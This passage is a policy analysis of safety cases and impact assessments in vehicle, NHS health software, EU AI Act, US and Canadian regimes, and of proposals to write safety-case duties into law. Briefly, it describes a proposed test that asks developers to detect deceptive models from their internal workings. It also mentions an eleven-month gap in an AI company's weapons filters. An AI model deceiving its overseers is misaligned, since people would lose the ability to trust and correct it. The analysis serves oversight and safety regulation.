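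The American car industry's main lobby, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), supported the UN rules but objected to much of the January draft. It argued that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth required. The draft also set no time limit for the assessment and no procedure for appeals. It required an independent review of each safety case without stating whether the reviewer could be an employee of the manufacturer, which the Alliance wanted to allow. Consumer Reports (2026), the American product-testing organisation, warned by contrast that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent assesses them.

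The Alliance is probably right about capacity, and Wilkinson thought any safety case regime would fail without an expert regulator. But the Alliance's alternative for the United States is to review documents and conduct audits without holding up deployment. That would take much the same expertise, and the cars could already be on the road by the time anyone applied it.

Governments are looking for gaps in the rules. In October 2026, according to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK found that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching provision for assessing them, so a manufacturer could breach one without any assessor having to check for it. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. A safety case cannot easily split such a system into one part that detects a cyclist and another that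 decides to brake, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. The American regulator is planning voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

### The "careful and competent" driver in Great Britain

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a national decision to the technical approval. The Secretary of State for Transport authorises a vehicle only if it passes a self-driving test, which requires it to be capable of travelling autonomously, safely and legally, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The Secretary of State judges this with the help of a statement of safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for Britain's roads to be safer with them than without them.

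The first aim is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. If reckless drivers covered a tenth of all miles and caused half of all crashes, the remaining drivers would crash 44% less often per mile than the average, and a self-driving car would have to do at least as well. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet that standard.

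A fleet could achieve the first aim but not the second. If driverless taxis became so cheap that people took them instead of trains, road deaths could rise even if every taxi drove well.

Nobody has settled how to measure a careful and competent driver. The UN rules use almost the same standard, and both Consumer Reports and the Alliance complained that the standard lacks objective criteria. Until researchers have developed a benchmark, the Alliance would rely on the "absence of unreasonable risk", which nobody has quantified either.

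It is not yet settled how safety cases will fit into the British scheme. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements for approval, with British authorisation as a further step, and advises developers to prepare robust safety cases. If so, the minister would probably decide on authorisation after another body had assessed the case. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) had earlier proposed that, for low-speed vehicles, the manufacturer write a safety case for the vehicle and the operator write another for the service. That division would suit the Act, which makes one company responsible for how the vehicle drives and, when nobody inside is in charge, a separate operator responsible for roadworthiness and breakdowns.

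An authorisation must name the features that passed the test, so a manufacturer cannot use approval of one feature to cover another, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Companies must then disclose safety data or face criminal penalties, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on safety*. The Secretary of State must also assess the performance of self-driving vehicles every year, using the same safety principles as at authorisation. These assessments could show that a claim the government accepted was wrong, and the Act allows it to suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

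Much of this has yet to be implemented. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the government proposed ten safety principles in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. Ministers planned to have the detailed regulations ready by the second half of 2027, according to the UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

### Health software in England

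British officials have also asked whether a supplier could have its driving software approved separately from the car. This would avoid reassessing the same software for every type of vehicle, but the officials warned that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. In England, safety cases for health software are already divided between the maker and the user, and the results are not encouraging.

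The Health and Social Care Act 2012 makes two standards for health software compulsory. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use the software. Under each standard, a clinical safety officer oversees work that includes keeping a hazard log and writing a clinical safety case report, as NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes. NHS organisations must not buy a product that lacks DCB0129 assurance or put one into use without DCB0160 assurance.

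In its report, the manufacturer covers the risks it has identified, the controls built into the software, and any controls it transfers to the user. According to NHS guidance, the organisation deploying the software has a right to ask for this report and must make sure someone carries out the transferred controls.

In the triage example, the supplier can test how often its software ranks a critical patient too low, so its safety case should include a claim about that error rate. If the supplier relies on nurses to catch the errors, it transfers that control to the hospital, which must show that its nurses do catch them. A hospital that skips DCB0160 may still have a supplier's report on file that lists the nurses' check as a safeguard, even though nobody has established whether the check works.

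Many hospitals do skip it. Nobody had published figures on compliance, so a national study led by Oskrochi, head of safety at the company Curistica, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Of these, 178 supplied at least partial data, covering 14,747 deployments of digital health products. In the median organisation, only 25.6% of the products were fully assured, according to Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. For NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, the figure was 24.5%.

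These figures show that a legal duty to write safety cases can exist for years while most organisations ignore it for most of their software. They do not show how many of the products are dangerous. Some unassured software is presumably harmless, and some assured software may have a poor safety case, since the study counted assurance without judging its quality.

Workload is a likely reason. The organisations that replied had about 83 deployments each. An organisation that started with no safety cases and completed one a week would need 19 months, and suppliers would have updated many of the products by then. A follow-up study, described in EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS*, recommends balancing central assessment with local risk management. A central body could check each manufacturer's safety case once, leaving each hospital to assess only what depends on its own staff and patients.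 Neither study establishes how well family doctors comply; the follow-up excluded primary and social care.

Enforcement is also weak. The ban on using unassured software applies to the organisation that wants to use it, and no outside body has to accept the safety case first. NHS England has begun to reconsider both standards in its *Review of digital clinical safety standards*.

### The EU's Model Report

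The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. A company can meet these duties by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The code requires the company to write a Model Report that justifies in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A company that did both properly would have written much of a safety case.

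According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the developer gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before putting the model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that developers must repeat the risk assessment before a significant update, and thought the code went far beyond industry practice. Developers will often need state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

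The code lets each developer decide what "acceptable" means, so a developer with lenient criteria can truthfully report that its model meets them. The developer must justify its criteria, and the AI Office can challenge that justification, but the AI Office does not set the objective itself.

The AI Office also does not approve models before release. A developer with a weak report can still release its model, and the Commission can then demand changes or, under the AI Act, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The AI Office could begin enforcing the rules in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Developers must report serious incidents quickly, and within two days if a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure.

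### Publishing a framework, auditing it and proving safety

American states require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report such incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer covered. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

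Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards to any model that solves more than 50% of a set of hacking challenges, and its new model solves 43%. Because the framework is public, outsiders can see the threshold and criticise it. An auditor checking compliance with the framework would confirm that the developer ran the test properly and could release the model without the safeguards. If the developer had set the threshold at 90%, it could have passed the same audit with a far more dangerous model. In a safety case, the developer would also have to show that a model scoring 43% could not enable a serious attack.

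An audit of this kind is still worth having, because the auditor looks at what the company's staff actually did. Anthropic's biological weapons filters had a gap that lasted eleven months, and an annual audit might have found it sooner. But such audits also give companies a reason to make vague promises, because it is easier to show that a company ignored a threshold it named than that it failed to take "appropriate measures". A legislator who wants useful audits therefore has to require specific promises.

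When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. This comes a little closer to a safety case, but the law does not require the developer to show that the risk is acceptable.

A developer can use much the same framework in Europe and California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) draws mainly on the EU code, but also on other sources, including SB 53. It has sections on what a Model Report should contain and when to update it. A developer that has already written a serious Model Report for the EU would have little extra work if a state began requiring one.

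### The regimes compared

Only the vehicle rules combine an external standard with a public authority that can say no before use.

| Regime | Author | Standard | Reviewer | Power to refuse | Publication | Duty to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Vehicle manufacturer | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | National approval authority | Yes, before sale | No general duty to publish the safety case | Yes, using monitoring and incident reports |
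| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (detailed rules unfinished) | Company seeking authorisation | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall | Secretary of State | Yes, before authorisation | Not settled for safety cases | Companies disclose safety data, and the government assesses performance yearly |
| DCB0129 | Software manufacturer | Its own criteria for clinical risk | Its clinical safety officer, then the NHS buyer | The buyer must not buy without assurance | None, but NHS users can request the report | Yes, when the software changes |
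| DCB0160 | NHS organisation using the software | Its own criteria for clinical risk | Its own clinical safety officer | The organisation must stop itself | None | Yes, when the software or its use changes |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Model developer | Its own criteria, which it must justify | AI Office | Not before release, but the Commission can act later | A summary, where this helps to assess or reduce risk | Yes, when the justification weakens |
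| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Its own framework | Nobody before release | No | The framework | Yearly review of the framework |
| SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Its own framework | Independent auditor, from 2028 | No | The framework | Yearly audit |

These regimes can leave gaps in the oversight of a single product. Suppose the hospital's supplier builds its triage software on a general-purpose model. The model's developer may have sent a Model Report to the AI Office, but an English hospital has no right to see it. Even if the hospital could see it, the report would cover dangers such as help with weapons, not whether the model underestimates the urgency of heart attacks. DCB0129 makes the supplier responsible for the safety of its product, but doesn't let it require the model's developer to share test results or warn of updates.

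## What mandatory impact assessments ask for and what can be checked

In the EU, the supplier of the triage software would be in a stronger position. The supplier and the developer of the general-purpose model would have to agree in writing on the supplier's information and technical access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act. The agreement must let the supplier comply fully with the Act, and a breach can lead to a fine.

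The Act lists emergency triage software as a high-risk use, so it puts duties on both the supplier and the hospital. The supplier, as provider, must run a risk management system, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment. A public hospital, as deployer, must write a fundamental rights impact assessment. Neither has to write a safety case, though their documents would contain many of its parts.

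### The provider's documents

The risk management duties in the European Commission's *Article 9* require the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, reduce them, and keep reviewing them throughout the system's life. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

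The article does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable, so in practice the provider does. A company with lenient criteria can therefore pass its own tests, as it can under the EU's code for general-purpose models. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, does not change this. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This is understandable, since one limit could hardly suit both exam marking and border control.

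Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or through technical information for the deployer. For example, a provider can warn hospitals that nurses may over-rely on its software, but it can do little about a hospital having too few nurses.

The technical documentation comes closer to a safety case. The amended Act requires the provider to write it so as "to demonstrate" that the system complies. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, it must include:

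- the intended purpose, the version, and the design choices with the assumptions behind them
- the accuracy expected overall and for specific groups of people
- the tests, with logs and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
- the reasons why the performance metrics suit the system
- the risk management system, the human oversight needed, and the plan for monitoring the system in use

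An inspector could check most of this, but the list does not include an explanation of why the test results make the remaining risk acceptable. The supplier could file a signed report showing a 5.2% error rate and a description of its risk management process without connecting the two. A strict authority might object that such a file does not "demonstrate" compliance with Article 9, because that article requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. This seems a fair reading, but no authority has tested it yet, because the duties do not apply until December 2027.

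### Who checks the provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers check their own compliance in seven of the eight areas on the Act's high-risk list, including education, employment, public benefits and law enforcement. They follow a procedure called internal control, in which no outsider reads the technical documentation before the system goes on sale. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* describes three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match that documentation.

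The eighth area is biometrics, which includes facial recognition. A provider of a biometric system may use internal control only if it has fully applied the official standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products. This body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*.

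Products already covered by EU safety law keep their existing procedure, with the AI requirements added. The hospital's triage software may also count as a medical device, in which case the supplier follows the medical device procedure. For many devices, that procedure requires assessment by an outside organization called a notified body. An outsider might therefore assess the software that ranks patients, while the company that sells software for ranking benefit claimants assesses its own, even though both programs do equally consequential work.

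The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law. It has to consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### The deployer's assessment

The European Parliament added the duty to assess fundamental rights to the Commission's original proposal, and member states contested it, according to Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover anyone who uses AI to run critical infrastructure, or a private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants, unless that employer provides a public service.

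The European Commission's *Article 27* lists six things an impact assessment must contain. The second column below gives invented entries for the triage software, each of which would probably satisfy the article's wording.

| Required content | What the hospital might write | What a reviewer would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The software proposes a level, and a nurse confirms or raises it | What nurses do when the department is full |
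| The period and frequency of use | Every adult arrival, 60,000 a year, for 12 months | What would end the period early |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | All adult patients, especially those over 75 or in need of an interpreter | How many critical patients each group contains |
| The specific risks of harm to them | A critical patient may wait too long | How often this will happen, and how often is acceptable |
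| How human oversight will work | A nurse checks every level | What share of the software's errors nurses correct |
| What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | Staff rank by hand, and patients can complain to the hospital | The error rate at which the hospital will stop using the software |

The hospital must complete the assessment before it first uses the system and update it when any of these elements changes. It may rely on earlier assessments of similar cases or on one done by the provider. Since July 2026, it may also copy or refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. This saves work, but a hospital that copies too much could produce an assessment that focuses on data and neglects the effects on patients.

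The hospital then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. Article 27 sets no waiting period and does not require the authority to approve anything or to reply. The hospital could submit a form reporting that its software ranked one in ten critical patients who used an interpreter too low, and start using the software the same day.

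The authority can still investigate, and under its general powers it can order changes or take a dangerous system off the market. Deployers have a reason to be vague, because a frank assessment makes intervention more likely. EU data protection law handles this better. An organisation that finds a high risk it cannot reduce must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data, and the authority can forbid it.

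The Spanish consumer organisation CECU objects to the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025). Gill-Pedro is more hopeful and calls the assessment a critical lever for member states that want to protect fundamental rights. That could prove right, but only if governments choose to use the assessment this way, since Article 27 does not oblige them to.

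### Dates, templates, standards and assessment bodies

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before the deadline.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance, with a template, on monitoring systems in use |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for systems classified by their use, including the Article 27 assessment |
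| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing product assessment bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for systems covered by product safety law |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Privately operated systems that predate the duties are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private clinic that installs triage software in November 2027 could run it for years without any of these documents, as long as nobody significantly redesigns it.

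The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) says that delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements made compliance harder than expected. Both tasks were still unfinished when the law passed.

The AI Office is responsible for writing the official questionnaire for Article 27. Deployers who want to start earlier can use ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which divides the work into five phases and includes its own questionnaire. Mantelero (2024) also proposes elements for a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. A good template could fix much of the weakness shown in the table above, for example by including a field for the expected error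 rate, but a template could also reduce the assessment to ticking boxes.

A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply, but only once the EU's Official Journal cites that standard. The quality management standard is the furthest along. Its approval vote closed in June 2026, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gave 4 August as the publication date. The risk management draft went out for comment in May 2026, and Germany's consultation on it ran until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for a draft on logging, six months before providers need it.

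To save time, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that they could skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation went well. If they skip the vote, comments from the consultation go into the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A flaw that a hospital or charity points out during the consultation could therefore remain in the first version, which providers will use when the duties begin.

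Outside assessors may be scarce as well. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that governments might not start designating bodies under the AI Act until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate them and then assess every AI medical device that needs it. The Omnibus eases the problem by letting existing notified bodies assess AI products for an interim period if they meet certain conditions. But the preamble limits this period to 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the product duties begin. If bodies put off applying for full designation, suppliers could be left with no one to assess their products.

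### Canada's score and its consequences

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019, requires officials to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before their department puts an automated decision system into use. This online questionnaire covers the system, the decision, the data and the people affected. Each answer carries points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines an impact level from I to IV. A second group of questions covers safeguards such as consultation and bias testing. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the tool lowers the impact score by 15%.

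| Level | Score | Peer review | Human involvement | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | Up to 25% | None | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | One outside expert, or an equivalent | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| III: high | 51–75% | As for level II | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
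| IV: very high | 76–100% | Two experts, or an equivalent | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

At every level, the department must publish the completed assessment. From level II upwards, it must also publish the peer review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use.

This has an advantage over Article 27, because anyone can look up the consequences of the answers. If a level III system rejects applications with no person involved, an outsider can see the breach without technical knowledge. Officials can also use the score to learn early in a project what they will have to do.

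However, the score depends on how much is at stake and how many safeguards officials report, not on how well the system works, so a system with a 2% error rate could score the same as one with a 20% error rate. Suppose a benefits system scores 54%, which is level III. If officials report enough safeguards, the score falls to about 46%, or level II. The department then no longer needs a person to make the final decision or its deputy head to approve the system, although nobody has shown that the safeguards work.

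Peer review could fill this gap, since an expert can ask for the test results. But the department chooses the expert, and the directive sets no risk threshold for the expert to apply. The directive also covers only federal institutions, so it excludes hospitals, which the provinces run.

### US federal agencies and California

The rules for American federal agencies come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before deployment, monitoring, human oversight, a way to appeal and an impact assessment.

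The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its potential effects, its costs and the plan for reassessing it. Two further elements come from safety cases: someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it, and a named official must accept the risk. An agency that does not meet the minimum practices must stop using the system.

The memorandum's requirements are stronger on paper than Article 27's. Their weakness is that the agency itself decides whether its system is high-impact, picks the reviewer and accepts the risk. Its chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations. The budget office can ask for the records, but the public mainly sees an annual inventory of AI uses and summaries of the waivers. A later administration could also replace the memorandum without a vote in Congress.

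Since January 2026, regulations under California's privacy law have required larger businesses to assess certain risky uses of personal data, including automated decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education and health care. The business must describe the benefits, the harms and its safeguards, record who approved the assessment, and state whether it will go ahead with the use. It has until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before the rules took effect.

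From April 2028, businesses will send California's privacy agency a short summary of these assessments and a statement, signed under penalty of perjury, that they did the work. They must hand over the full document only if the agency or the state's attorney general demands it, and then they have 30 days. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit uses whose risks to privacy outweigh their benefits, but the business itself judges whether they do. Automated decisions can trigger an assessment, but a decision does not count as automated if a person who understands the output reviews it and has authority to change it. The business also judges whether that condition is met.

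### What organisations do in practice

The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how organisations were preparing, based on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in five countries about AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. None of these providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most concentrated on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risk.

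Some organisations relied on informal habits. One that used AI to search for information about asylum seekers' home countries treated respect for the right to asylum as an "unspoken premise". An employer measured bias by age and gender, which raised awareness but led to no new process or policy. A school system told parents in a letter that the AI analysis of their children's reading was "completely objective".

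People also missed the rights most relevant to their own work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. They relied heavily on human oversight as a safeguard, with little evidence about whether it works.

The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before any of the duties applied or official guidance existed, and the sample was small. They are better evidence of where organisations started than of how they will behave under the law. Awareness of discrimination had improved since a similar study in 2020, but FRA found that this did not necessarily lead to better assessments.

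The most worrying answers were about whether the rules apply at all. A provider whose system falls in a high-risk area can exempt it by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". One provider thought software that assesses young children's reading fit that description. Another respondent thought a system was not high-risk because existing safeguards had ruled out any danger, which is the claim an assessment should test. People who worked with the same system sometimes classified it differently.

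A provider that uses this exemption must still enter the system in an EU database. Under the original Act, the entry included a short summary of the provider's reasons. The Omnibus removed that summary. Authorities can still request the full reasoning, but journalists and patient groups can no longer read the summary.

Since July 2023, New York City employers who use automated tools in hiring have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Outsiders could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs did not influence decisions enough for the law to apply.

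In 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's regulator had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors who looked at the same companies found at least 17 possible problems. The bias audits of hiring software also have no pass mark, so an employer can publish a large disparity between groups and keep using the tool. These audits are narrower than an impact assessment, but the same trouble would arise wherever an organisation decides for itself whether it has to publish.

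### Which parts of a safety case are missing

Measured against five parts of a safety case, each of these regimes has gaps.

| Regime | Stated criterion | Explicit argument | Evidence attached | Independent check | Power to refuse before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU provider | Yes, but the provider sets it | Only if "demonstrate" implies one | Yes, in the provider's file | For regulated products and some biometrics | A notified body can withhold its certificate; elsewhere nobody can |
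| EU deployer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Canada | No, the score only sets duties | No | Published answers, and a review from level II | From level II, by an expert the department picks | Deputy head at level III, Treasury Board at level IV |
| US federal agencies | No common one | No | Test records, held by the agency | A colleague from outside the project | The agency itself |
| California | Benefits against risks, as the business sees them | Partly | No | No | The business itself |

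The explicit argument is the part most often missing. Every regime requires a description of risks and safeguards, but none plainly requires the author to explain why the safeguards are enough. The EU deployer's row has the most gaps, although the deployer knows most about how people will use the system.

Some of the missing parts are already on file, and an EU authority can obtain them by demanding a provider's documentation and test data and by inspecting the provider's premises. Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documents through the market surveillance authority, and in some situations they can ask it to organise technical tests.

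The Omnibus gives the AI Office especially detailed powers. Its officials may question staff, copy records, order a company to provide access to its system and explain it, and bring in independent experts. A company that resists can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. But these powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority would oversee triage software built on another company's model.

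For the triage software, a determined authority could get this far:

| What the authority wants | Could it get it? |
|---|---|
| The supplier's limit on errors, and the date it chose that limit | Yes, because the Act requires thresholds set before testing |
| The test in which the software ranked 52 of 1,000 critical patients too low | Yes, with signed logs and the test data |
| The hospital's own limit | Only if its board happened to set one |
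| The reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable | It can ask, but the answer may be one that somebody composed after the decision |
| The share of errors that nurses correct | Only if the hospital measured it |
| A halt to the software | Yes, but probably after patients have been through it |

The nurses' correction rate is the hardest of these to obtain, because Article 27 requires the hospital only to describe how the nurses oversee the system. Even an authority with full inspection powers could find that the description is accurate but that nobody has measured the rate.

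An authority would also need a reason to examine the assessments it receives. FRA found in earlier research that some data protection authorities already lacked the resources for their work, and the AI Act gives several of them more work. An authority that receives hundreds of assessments and doesn't have to respond to any will probably read one only after a complaint.

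## Writing a safety case duty into impact assessment law

An authority could get the nurses' correction rate if the law required the hospital to show that its nurses correct enough of the software's errors. The law would also have to specify what correction rate is enough, who checks the hospital's claim, and what happens if it is false. Since 2024, researchers, two committees of the UK Parliament, the UN's human rights office and the AI company Anthropic have proposed answers to some of these questions. Only the researchers use the term "safety case" for the document they want.

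### What the proposals would require

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) makes the strictest proposal. A regulator would list the large-scale harms it worries about and set a risk limit for each. A developer could not build or deploy an advanced model until it had shown that each risk was below its limit. The evidence could cover the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. In one suggested test, the developer examines perhaps 100 models that give identical answers and must identify the deceptive ones from their internal workings.

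Their example limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons that threaten global security and 1 in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination. These figures are only illustrations, and a legislator would have to add the period each limit covers and the unit it applies to, such as a single model. If the first limit applied to each model and developers released 50 models a year, the total risk over ten years could reach 0.5%.

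Buhl and colleagues describe a gentler start, in which a government could require developers to submit a safety case when they deploy a frontier model, without giving the regulator power to penalise them or stop the release. The regulator would gain practice in reviewing safety cases, and the government could add powers later if the evidence justified them. A regulator could also use safety cases to judge whether a developer has met a legal duty to manage risk, either before release or afterwards, when deciding whether the developer was negligent.

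They think safety cases work better than detailed rules when nobody knows which precautions are enough, rules are slow to change, developers know more than the regulator, the stakes are high, and the law covers a few companies that can afford the work. Frontier AI probably meets most of these conditions. But an impact assessment law may cover thousands of hospitals, schools and employers, many of them short of money, which is a strong reason not to demand a safety case from all of them.

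In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI bill and a single AI regulator. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). Everyone in the supply chain would also have to carry out due diligence to find and prevent unacceptable risks, to an extent that depends on their role and the gravity of the risk. The committee objects that powerful developers can now pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to spot a risk or prevent harm.

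The committee drafted no clauses. A safety case would be the natural document for an applicant to submit, but ministers might ask only for an assessment like the one in Article 27 of the EU AI Act. The regulator would then have the power to refuse a system but little evidence to justify doing so.

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Four of these are the lack of defined risk thresholds, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, and powers to restrict or halt deployment. A law that filled these four gaps would need something very like a safety case, though the committee's summary does not use the term.

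In a 2026 report, the UN human rights office recommends independent human rights impact assessments and public registries of the AI systems that governments use, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. The office also says states should check a system throughout its life instead of once, and should not use it if they can't effectively reduce a serious risk. A state would still need to establish that it had reduced the risk, and it could use a safety case to do so.

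Anthropic's draft bill for the US Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, would put the burden of proof on the government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer holds most of the evidence, so the government would often struggle to prove this in time. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

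| Proposal | Safety case | Who has to show what | Who could stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Named | The developer shows that each risk is below the regulator's limit | The regulator, before development or deployment |
| Buhl and colleagues | Named | The developer argues that the system is safe enough | Nobody in the gentler version; the regulator in the stricter one |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Implied | The applicant satisfies the regulator, by means not yet settled | The regulator, before use |
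| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Implied | The developer supplies safety evidence, and someone independent verifies it | A public body with new powers to restrict or halt deployment |
| UN human rights office | Implied in part | The state assesses the effects on human rights and reduces serious risks | The state, by not using the system or by banning it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Neither | The government proves an imminent catastrophic risk | A court |

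The British government has so far adopted some of the principles but none of the duties. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it has not introduced them, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by mid-October. The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners published Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

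On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four "guardrails", including that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, wrote that the Prime Minister had picked up many of the principles in *Guardrails for growth*, written by the committee that Byrne chairs. But in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the government asks companies to be transparent and offers them independent evaluation by the AI Security Institute. It does not announce an AI safety bill, so a company can still decline.

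### Three ways to write the duty

A legislator who wants safety cases for high-risk deployments could require one in every impact assessment, use the assessment to decide which systems need one, or keep safety cases voluntary and reward their use.

Requiring a safety case in every assessment would prevent anyone from escaping the duty by misclassifying a system, but the number of systems makes this difficult. The NHS study of digital health products covered 14,747 deployments in 178 organisations. Most are probably not AI, but the number gives a sense of scale. If each review took ten working days, reviewing them all would occupy about 670 people for a year. Ten days is also very little compared with the four person-months spent on the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. Overloaded reviewers would probably check only that each document had the right headings.

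Under a screening design, everyone completes a short assessment, and only systems that could do serious harm need a safety case. If 3% of the assessed deployments needed one, 20 reviewers could review those safety cases in a year.

The voluntary design borrows from the EU, where following an official standard earns a legal presumption of compliance. A company that obtained an independent reviewer's approval for its safety case would earn the same presumption, and an authority that disagreed would have to prove the company wrong. Companies would gain legal certainty without the government forcing any of them to apply, but those with the worst evidence would have the least reason to do so.

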